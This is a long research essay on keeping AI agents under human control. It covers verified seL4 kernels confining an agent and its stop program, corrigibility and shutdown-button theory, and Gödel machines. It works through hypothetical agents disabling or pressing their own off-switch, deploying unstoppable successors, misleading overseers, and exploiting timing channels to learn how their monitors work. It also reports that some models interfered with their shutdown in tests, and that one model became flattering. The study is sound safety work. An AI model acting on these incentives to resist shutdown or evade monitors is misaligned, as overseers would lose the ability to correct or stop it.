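The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar second project to take about six. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the proof runs to 200,000 lines and covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

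Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, students who used the kernel in projects and other engineers who had started adapting it to a different processor found 16 defects. The team found another 144 through verification, so a developer who relied on ordinary use would have missed nine in ten of the defects now known. Many of the 144 were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

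### A two-program example of the integrity theorem

A kernel that matches its specification is only as safe as the specification. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later proved, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, that seL4 protects programs from each other. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, illustrates the result with two programs that share some memory and exchange messages, an arrangement that also suits the server company.

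Suppose the company runs its agent and a stop program on one computer under seL4. When an engineer gives the command, the stop program ends the agent. It also keeps a status page that the agent can read, and the agent can send it short messages. The company writes these permissions down as a policy:

| | Agent | Stop program | Status page | Message channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may | control fully | do nothing to | read | send |
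| The stop program may | control fully | control fully | read and write | receive |

A state of the computer "fits" this policy, p, if p includes every permission that exists in that state. Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems, which apply here as follows.

*Integrity.* If state s₀ fits p and the agent's request to the kernel leads to state s₁, then p allows the agent to cause every difference between s₀ and s₁.

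*Authority confinement.* The new state s₁ also fits p.

Authority confinement lets the same argument apply to each later request. Since s₁ fits p, the agent's next request can again change only what p allows, and it leads to a state s₂ that also fits p. After a million requests, the agent still cannot have gained any permission missing from its row, or altered the stop program except by delivering messages that program was waiting for. Between requests, the agent can write directly to memory, but the processor blocks any write outside the areas the kernel has assigned to the agent.

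The theorems allow a program to modify itself in any way and do not depend on what the agent is like, so they still apply if the agent rewrites its code or replaces its model, provided that the successor runs within the same permissions. This is a large advantage over a record of successful trials, which may not carry over to a new agent.

The theorems therefore give "incorruptible" one precise meaning: nothing the governed program does, including changing itself, can alter the mechanism or extend the program's authority.

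This is narrower than the ordinary meaning. An unaltered stop program would still be useless if the agent used all the processor's time. Preventing that requires a separate property, availability, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists as proved for some configurations of the kernel. The agent might also send false messages, or start work on another computer the stop program cannot reach.

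The theorems also don't cover the stop program itself, because they apply only while the program taking action doesn't have full control over any other program, and the stop program has full control over the agent. The company would have to verify the stop program separately. Sewell and colleagues had a similar case in a device that connects one terminal to different secure networks. A small trusted manager set up and removed a large, unverified copy of Linux, and the plan was to verify the manager and only confine Linux.

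Finally, somebody has to choose a sensible policy. Server administrators usually have full control of their machines. If the company gives the agent the same control, including over the stop program, the theorems no longer apply. To benefit from the proof, the company would have to restrict the agent's permissions, even though it bought the agent to manage everything.

### What the proof takes for granted

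Any proof about a computer starts from assumptions about it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them openly:

- the hardware works as the designers described it, and nobody has tampered with it;
- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct;
- the start-up code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel in a proper initial state;
- devices that can write directly to memory, without going through the processor, are either absent or well behaved.

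The designers originally had to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor. On some types of processor they no longer have to, because an automatic tool checks the translated kernel against the C code.

The specification might also be wrong. Klein and colleagues conceded a cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that their specification was a third of the length of the code and used simpler ideas, so mistakes were easier to find. The integrity proof partly supports their reply. It took about ten person-months, a small fraction of the original effort, and required no change to the kernel. An earlier proof about access control had already exposed a few permissions in the specification that made little sense, and the designers had removed them.

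The seL4 Foundation reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of code and equipment that the proof assumed to be correct, including the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code. They also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the one for multicore processors.

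This is the project's own account, but independent testers have found something similar elsewhere. They gave many compilers randomly generated programs and looked for wrong translations. CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, was the only one for which they found none, after about six years of processor time. Proof seems to work very well where it applies, and faults appear in the parts it doesn't cover. A regulator should therefore read the list of assumptions first, since it also shows where to test.

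Confidentiality is harder to prove than integrity. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel does not leak information between programs, but their proof covers only the routes in their model of the machine. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. In September 2026, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection* still described formal verification of the newest defences against timing leaks as a next step. Confidentiality would matter to an AI developer who wanted to stop a system from learning how its monitors work or passing information to another system.

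### The helicopter trials

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One was an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers rebuilt its mission software on seL4, verified some important components, and used the kernel to separate them from the rest. Professional attackers, then given control of a less important part of the software, failed to reach the parts that mattered for flight. A later attack during a flight also failed.

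By Anderson's standard, an unsuccessful attack is not evidence that a system is secure. The attack was still worth carrying out, because the proof covered only the kernel and the attack could have exposed a mistake elsewhere, such as in the permissions the engineers had chosen. The trials also give some reason to doubt Anderson's pessimism about adding security later. The engineers started with an existing aircraft and kept much of its software, although they first had to divide it into separate parts.

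The attackers in these trials were people with limited time. A very capable AI system might find a hardware weakness that they missed, but it could not make a valid proof false.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI that becomes much more capable than people, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is mathematically impossible. Under their proposal, people would state requirements, AI would help write programs and proofs that the programs meet those requirements, and computers would run only software that came with a proof. A short, simple program could check each proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

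Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more general, three-part scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than exclude it entirely.

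In the server example, the world model could describe how each command changes the company's files and backups. The specification could require that at least one complete backup always exists. The verifier would have to show that the agent never issues a sequence of commands that destroys the last backup. Proving this directly for a large neural network is far beyond current methods, but a verifier could check each proposed command before it runs and reject any that it cannot prove safe.

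### Proofs written with AI

Proof used to be too expensive for most software, but this objection has weakened quickly. In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* described a proof for xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and finished in 102 days, including the time spent developing a new method. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof covers the compiled program that the processor runs.

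The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of code. No one has to read all of it, because a proof checker called Rocq has verified it. The researchers still planned the work in detail and designed the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Other results support this. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 helped produce a 7,800-line proof for a compiler in about 96 hours, whereas a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, though people had already decided which theorems were worth proving.

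These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would make proofs much easier to find. The remaining human work is mostly deciding what to prove. If developers let an AI system write the specification as well, a checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification describes what they wanted.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly object to the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about it. A kernel's specification can be exact because it deals with memory and permissions, which engineers invented, whereas a rule such as "Do not help anyone to make a dangerous virus" involves biology, laboratories and the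 intentions of strangers. The seL4 Foundation also acknowledges that, even with all its mathematics, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in a million if the world model is right. Suppose the developers also think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and assume the worst if it is. The chance of a disaster is then at most

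0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 ≈ 1/100.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the world model. A better proof would hardly help, so the developers would have to improve the model or add a safeguard that does not depend on it.

One reply is that developers can prove that a small mechanism encloses the AI system, without proving anything about the system's effects on the world. Sewell and colleagues saw enclosing components as an important use of their theorem, because some, such as a copy of Linux with millions of lines of code, are too large to verify. A frontier model is also too large to verify. The enclosure's specification would cover only memory, devices and permissions, so developers could write it exactly. The enclosure could also serve as the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, since a proof gives engineers good reason to think it has no faults.

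I find this reply convincing for harms that require forbidden access, such as altering the stop program or deleting a protected backup. For harms the system can cause within its permissions, the reply has the same weakness as Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, which often lack the context to judge an action. For example, if the agent is allowed to install updates, the kernel will let it install a bad one. Anjana Rajan's keynote abstract in *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary systems, where every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole remains unpredictable.

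The enclosure must also fit the equipment that runs AI. Frontier models run on many computers at once, using multicore processors and accelerator chips that can write directly to memory. The seL4 proofs assume that devices with such access behave properly, and people found defects in some versions of seL4, including the multicore one. A developer would do better to put the stop program on a small separate computer that can cut off the others' power or network connections. The proof would then need to cover only that computer, although somebody would still have to test the switches and cables.

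Keeping a verified mechanism up to date also takes work. One new seL4 feature that affected how permissions work changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Smaller, self-contained additions took less than a week. AI help should reduce this work, but a developer still has good reason to choose a mechanism that rarely needs to change. The integrity theorem makes this possible, because the model inside the enclosure can change every week without anyone having to prove the kernel correct again.

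## The shutdown button problem

A verified kernel can prevent an agent from altering its stop program, but it doesn't change what the agent tries to achieve within its permissions. The server agent might still write a misleading report so that the engineers see no reason to stop it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that have no reason to resist shutdown.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. A corrigible agent also does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and creates new agents only if those are corrigible too. They thought that failing to make an agent corrigible would be reason enough to give up on a project, which is close to the strict requirement.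 Since nobody knew how to define all of corrigibility mathematically, they began with a small part of it, an agent with a shutdown button.

Their agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score for each possible outcome. It has no survival instinct, and it "prefers" one action to another only in the sense that it expects a higher score. The programmers have one score for the agent's normal task and another that rewards shutting down, and they have to combine the two. Soares and colleagues list five desiderata for the combined score:

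1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make others press it.
4. It has an incentive to build successors and other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task as well as it can.

### Why the agent disables its button

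Suppose the server agent gets 100 points for moving the company's files to new machines, and 0 if someone stops it first. Disabling the button costs it 1 point, because this takes a little time. The agent estimates a 10% chance that someone will press the button. Its expected scores are:

- if it leaves the button alone, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90;
- if it disables the button, 100 − 1 = 99.

The agent therefore disables the button, although nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on. It would do so whenever the chance of a press was above 1%.

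The programmers could subtract another 50 points for disabling the button. The agent would then leave the button alone, but it could still gain up to 10 points by avoiding a press in any way that the programmers' definition of "disabling" did not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They consider it unwise to build a system "that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

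The programmers might instead award points for shutting down, but they have to choose the right number. If the agent gets 150 points for being off and 100 for finishing, it will press its own button even if doing so loses it 1 point, because it still ends up with 149. If it can't reach the button, it might do damage on purpose so that somebody else presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has a reason to prevent a press if the award is too low and to cause one if it is too high.

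An award of exactly 100 points works here, because the agent expects 100 points if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it. But a change in the task's value can easily undo this. If the agent finds a better method that makes the task worth 120, it gets 118 points on average by leaving the button alone and 119 by disabling it, so it again has a reason to disable it. If the task turns out to be worth only 80, the agent does best by pressing the button itself.

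### Making the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a correction called utility indifference, which adjusts the award as the agent's prospects change. If N is the normal score and S the shutdown score, the agent receives N when nobody presses the button and S + f when somebody does. For each action a that the agent might take beforehand,

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

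where E stands for the expected value. The first term pays the agent whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing. The second cancels whatever it expects to earn by shutting down.

In the example, f is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. It would still lose 1 point by disabling the button, and gain nothing. If the task becomes worth 120, f rises to 120 and the agent still has no reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept any loss, however small, merely to make a press more or less likely.

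Unfortunately, this also means the agent will not spend resources to keep the button working. Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody ever would, so if an update cuts the cable to the button, the agent has no reason to spend even a minute repairing it.

The same fault affects successors. Suppose the server agent is about to install its next version, and connecting that version to the stop button would take half a point's worth of effort. Suppose also that the programmers have set the shutdown score at −1,000 if someone presses the button and the successor keeps running. The agent compares two options:

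- With the connection, the task is worth 99.5. If someone presses the button, the agent gets 0 + 99.5, which is also 99.5.
- Without the connection, the task is worth 100. If someone presses the button, the agent gets −1,000, but f is now 100 + 1,000, so its total is again 100.

To save half a point, the agent therefore leaves the successor without a working stop button. A larger penalty would not help, because f always cancels it. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

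They also found that the correction can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the correction would give the agent 10 points after a press as well. The agent now expects 10 points either way, so it builds the arm. More generally, the agent gains by arranging a shutdown whenever its results are poor, which violates the condition that it should not cause a press.

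Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this last fault. They were less hopeful about successors, because the agent cannot both ignore the button while it works and make an effort to preserve it. Somebody has to decide how much effort is enough, because without a limit the agent might spend all its time checking that it can be stopped.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later introduced a safety layer designed to remove a utility maximiser's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large class of universes he calls non-hostile. A developer would still need to show that the agent's real surroundings belong to that class.

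### An agent that is unsure what people want

Utility indifference treats a press of the shutdown button as an event to compensate for, while *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats it as information. The paper describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. Once the robot has thought of an action, it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

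Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off, and let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. If Δ is positive, the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone.

Suppose the server agent is deciding whether to delete a set of old files. It assigns an 80% chance to the deletion being worth 100 to the company and a 20% chance to it doing 200 worth of damage. Deleting the files now is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. If the agent waits for an engineer who always decides correctly, she allows only the good deletions, so waiting is worth 80 on average. The incentive to wait is therefore 40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, the agent never loses by waiting, and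 strictly gains if it assigns some chance to the action being good and some to it being bad.

The argument weakens when people make mistakes. If the engineer decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 80 − 120e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below a third. Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good. Acting at once is worth 97 and waiting is worth 99 − 101e, so the agent should wait only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. A more confident agent is less likely to wait, even if its confidence is misplaced. If she approves everything without reading it, Δ is zero and the agent gains nothing from asking her.

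Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how sharply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions follow the action's value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if presses were random. In some cases the second term should outweigh the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

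A designer could make the robot very unsure of everything, but that would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. A real agent might learn what people want in other ways, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it could have a reason to disable its switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

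Soares and colleagues had a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent that is programmed to maximise people's internal satisfaction but isn't sure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will learn which drug people prefer, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them, because it is certain that it should maximise satisfaction, which is the part its programmers got wrong. Judged by the five desiderata, the off-switch game gives an agent good reasons to accept shutdown and not to provoke it, provided the agent already cares about the right things and deals with competent people, but the game does not cover successor agents.

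### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to establish how general the problem is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's first theorem, which rests on six assumptions about an agent:

- its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
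- it does not mind if probability shifts between prospects to which it is indifferent;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome it expects after a press, it will press the button itself.

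Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. The agent has preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. It prefers collecting five coins in an hour to collecting three in an hour, but has no preference between an hour with three coins and a day with five hundred. Adding one coin to the day would make an indifferent agent choose it, but an agent that lacks a preference could still choose either. Small changes in its prospects therefore do not give it a motive to stay on.

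Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested this in 2026 by training agents in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. Cullen's team measured two properties. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

summed over the possible lengths l of the game. With two lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent brings about each of them half the time, and falls to about 0.47 if the agent chooses one of them nine times in ten. Usefulness compares the coins that the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

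Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000. A neutral agent plays each game half the time and averages about 500 coins, whereas an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 1,000. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects as many coins as possible in each length of game. Adding coins to the long game can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen's team acknowledged that their measure departs from the everyday meaning of usefulness.

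For the server company, the loss might be tolerable if the engineers fixed the length of each job, because the agent would then have no choice of lengths to be neutral about. However, in Thornley's version of the problem, the agent need only shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause a press of the button, and otherwise work competently, so a developer who met all three conditions would still have to deal with successors separately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds incomplete preferences to a version of the off-switch game in which the agent can block a shutdown, cause one, or defer to a person.

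### Shutdown as something people have to ask for

An agent may obey every command and still do harm if nobody tells it to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define a property of the agent and its overseer together, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- *Obedience:* if the overseer asks for a shutdown, the system shuts down.
- *Vigilance:* the overseer asks for a shutdown whenever the available information suggests that continuing would be worse than stopping.
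- *Caution:* shutting down immediately would not be expected to leave people worse off than a baseline of zero.

Together these guarantee that people are not left worse off on average. If the agent does something harmful in expectation, the overseer stops it, and stopping it does no harm.

*Human Control* also separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. It counts the system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too. For the server agent, these could include its scheduled scripts. The definition therefore covers at least the subagents that exist when the command arrives.

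Vigilance is the hardest part for a developer to demonstrate because it is a property of the staff. The engineer who has stopped reading her two hundred daily approvals isn't vigilant, and changing the agent's goals wouldn't fix that. A rule based on shutdown instructability would have to test the staff as well as the agent, preferably at the end of a long shift, when they are likely to be tired. Developers would also still have to find an agent that obeys, because the definition doesn't explain how to build one.

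### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a theoretical solution to the shutdown button problem. Its agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which both the human and the agent have incomplete information. The agent has five separate scores, in order of importance: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that success at the task can never compensate for a safety failure.

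Suppose the task score lies between −100 and 100. Weights of 403, 203, 202, 201 and 1 can then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once, so waiting gains it 2 × 403 = 806 points. Acting at once could gain it at most 404 points for telling the truth instead of lying, 201 for avoiding side effects and 200 for the task, a total of 805. It could gain nothing for keeping the switch accessible, because waiting already earns the full score for that. The agent therefore always waits.

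Nayebi's agent avoids some weaknesses of the original game because it waits regardless of what it believes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. In Nayebi's model, the extra information doesn't affect whether the agent waits, and the agent also defers to people who make mistakes. He proves that, in a single round, it meets every desideratum except the one on successors.

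Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on balance and that a beneficial one can resist shutdown. To show that his agent benefits people, he has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt did. This assumption is demanding for an agent that asks permission for everything, because the server company would have to properly consider a request for every restart and update.

In practice, a developer would train the agent to estimate the five scores, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi shows that the chance of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to these errors, and that wider gaps between the weights make larger errors tolerable. But his bound uses the largest error in any possible situation. Testers can measure errors only in the situations they try, so they may miss the largest one.

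Nayebi claims a similar bound for agents that work over many steps and create other agents. The bound would cover these successors as long as the agent has learned its scores accurately enough. He adds that if an attacker has altered an agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the safety conditions, although checks over a fixed number of steps remain feasible. A developer trying to prove an arbitrary successor safe would face the same obstacle.

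### Scoring each action as if corrections could be refused

Nayebi's agent needs five carefully chosen goals, whereas *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. The method first gives the agent a way to refuse corrections, including shutdown, without penalty. It then predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused them. The agent receives this predicted value as an immediate reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting corrections. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

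The numbers from the first example show the effect. The task is worth 100, disabling the button subtracts 1, the chance of a stop request is 10%, and the bonus is 1.

| The agent's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse to stop | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the button alone and stop if asked | 90 | 101 |
| Disable the button and refuse to stop | 99 | 99 |
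| Disable the button but be willing to stop | 99 | 100 |

The agent does best under the original goal by ignoring the request, but under the transformed goal it does best by leaving the button alone and stopping if asked. It no longer has a reason to disable the button, because the prediction is already calculated as if the agent could refuse without losing anything. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone sends a correction.

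Hudson claims the method meets all the desiderata except the one on successors, and adds an extension meant to make any new agents corrigible too. If the extension works in practice, this is the most complete answer so far, because it addresses successors without the constant requests for permission that Nayebi's agent makes.

However, it shares a weakness with utility indifference. By Hudson's definition, a corrigible agent chooses the actions it would choose if its goal were certain to last. If the fastest server update breaks the stop command, the agent has no reason to choose a slower one. The engineers then lose their stop command even though the agent isn't trying to escape control. Hudson recognises the related problem that the method does not discourage the agent from blocking corrections when doing so doesn't set back its goal, and recommends building the correction channel so that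 disrupting it would. The engineers could also include a working stop command in the original goal, but they would then have to specify what "working" means.

A regulator may also be uneasy about giving an agent a real option to refuse shutdown and relying on training to keep the agent from using it. A badly trained agent might refuse shutdown without needing to disable the button.

The experiments are encouraging but small. Hudson trained agents in two gridworlds, one involving shutdown and the other a major change of goal, and reports that they learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds tests on language models writing code. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, models with the transformed goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody corrected them. The goals in these tests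 were part of the models' instructions, so the results show that a model can follow such a goal when asked to, but not that training can make the goal last.

### Developers already correct their models

A sceptic could reply that this mathematics seems unnecessary. Developers routinely retrain, restrict and withdraw models without resistance from the models. Hudson mentions a model that became too flattering because its training rewarded users' approval, and OpenAI corrected it after release. Present models also don't obviously maximise a single fixed score, so a theorem about agents that do may not apply to them.

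Soares and colleagues accepted much of this in 2015. They wrote that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down, and that the problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people who might use it. Hudson replies that correction has worked so far because models either accepted it or were unable to resist. People cannot tell which from a record of successful corrections, and only acceptance would still protect them from a more capable model. In tests, some models have already interfered with their own shutdown, although Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to predict what they would do in a catastrophe.

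Thorstad also questions what Thornley's theorem establishes, because it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop gives the agent new information, since people who ask urgently probably know of some danger. An agent that cares about human wishes could therefore prefer to continue when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does, much as a dog gives up food it wants when its owner tells it to. To conclude that shutdown would fail in a catastrophe, one has to assume that the agent cares very little about what people want, and Thorstad thinks nobody has properly defended that assumption.

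This is a good argument against treating resistance as the likely outcome. It is weaker against a prerequisite for deployment, which would require the developer to show that the agent does care enough, or that the stop command works even if it doesn't. Developers cannot use the formal results to show that a present-day model cares enough, because those results apply to agents with known goals, and developers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights. A developer could train a model towards one of these designs and test the result, but would then face the usual limits of testing. Whichever design the server company chose, an engineer would have to keep checking that the stop command still works, since most of these agents would have no reason to check it themselves.

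## The Gödel machine: changing oneself only on proof

Successors caused trouble for nearly every agent designed around the shutdown button. One way to deal with them is to let a system change itself only after it has proved that the change is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a very general form of this idea, in which a program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will earn a higher score. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. Schmidhuber wanted a better problem solver, not a safer one, so his design has no off-switch. But it raises the question of what a system would have to prove about its off-switch before changing itself.

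### What the machine proves before a rewrite

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

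The searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove that they are worth making. It stops when it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

u(rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t).

The machine then checks that time t has not already passed, and hands control to the new program.

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side counts the better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose the server agent earns 1 point an hour and has 1,000 hours left. It has found a rewrite that takes five hours to install and then doubles its earnings. If it keeps its present code, after 100 hours it will find another rewrite, which triples the original rate and takes no time to install. Its expected totals are:

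- if it keeps the present code, 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800;
- if it installs the first rewrite and this deletes the proof searcher, 995 × 2 = 1,990;
- if it installs the first rewrite and this leaves the searcher intact, 95 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,890.

The agent therefore installs the first rewrite only if it can still find the second one afterwards. Schmidhuber proves that every change the machine makes is worth more than waiting for a better one, provided its axioms do not contradict each other. The machine only has to prove which total is larger, not calculate either one exactly. It ignores any improvement it cannot prove, whether its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. This is one reason to consider programs that rewrite themselves by trial instead.

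The machine may change almost anything about itself. It can replace its axioms, and it can replace its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It might spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware, or delete its proof searcher if the best it can do is repeat one simple action forever. An off-switch has no special status in this design, so the machine would remove it if it could prove that it would get more utility without one.

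### Adding a condition about control

Before the machine can prove "and my control mechanism still works", engineers have to express that phrase in mathematics. They could use the claim from the safety case that nothing is still acting on the agent's behalf 60 seconds after a stop command. The axioms would then have to describe the stop program, the network and every machine the agent can use. If someone moves a cable after the engineers write the axioms, the machine's proofs will be about the old network. Schmidhuber also accepts that real hardware makes errors, so the machine could prove only that the command will very probably work.

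The engineers also have to decide whether to put the condition in the utility function or keep it separate. If the utility function awards 1,000 points for a working stop command, the machine will give up the command to gain 1,001 points from faster work. A separate condition prevents this by letting the machine rewrite itself only if the new code earns more points *and* the stop command still works.

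Requiring proof only that the stop command works in the next version is still too weak. The machine could install a version in which the command works, but which no longer has to prove anything about the command before its next rewrite. That version would meet the requirement, and could then remove the command if it found that doing so would slightly increase its utility. The utility function covers the rest of the machine's life, so the condition about control has to as well. The machine must prove that the stop command will keep working whatever later versions do.

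Even then, Schmidhuber's machine needs a proof only for rewrites. The program that deals with the outside world acts without one, so it could cut off the stop program with a clumsy change to the network. The engineers would have to extend the proof requirement to such actions. They would also have to establish themselves that the first version is under control, because the machine needs no proof to stay as it is.

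A simpler solution is to put the stop program and the condition in memory that the machine cannot rewrite. Schmidhuber already reserves a few areas of memory for the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data. But he stresses that his optimality theorem requires all software to be modifiable, so engineers who protect the condition this way lose the guarantee that the machine's changes are the best possible. That is probably a small loss for a developer who has to satisfy a regulator.

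### No general test for keeping control

No program can read any AI system's code and determine whether the system will ever disable its controls. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no program can determine whether any given program will ever harm people, and the same argument works for disabling controls.

The argument relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. Now suppose somebody has a perfect tester for loss of control:

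1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, disables its own off-switch.
3. The new program disables its off-switch if T finishes on I, and otherwise never does.
4. The tester's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes on I. Since this works for every T and I, the tester solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

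Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

However, as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Engineers may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. They can also avoid deciding the hard cases. A gatekeeper like the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal could reject any program that comes without a proof, in this case a proof that it preserves the controls. The gatekeeper would also reject some safe programs because nobody has proved that they are safe.

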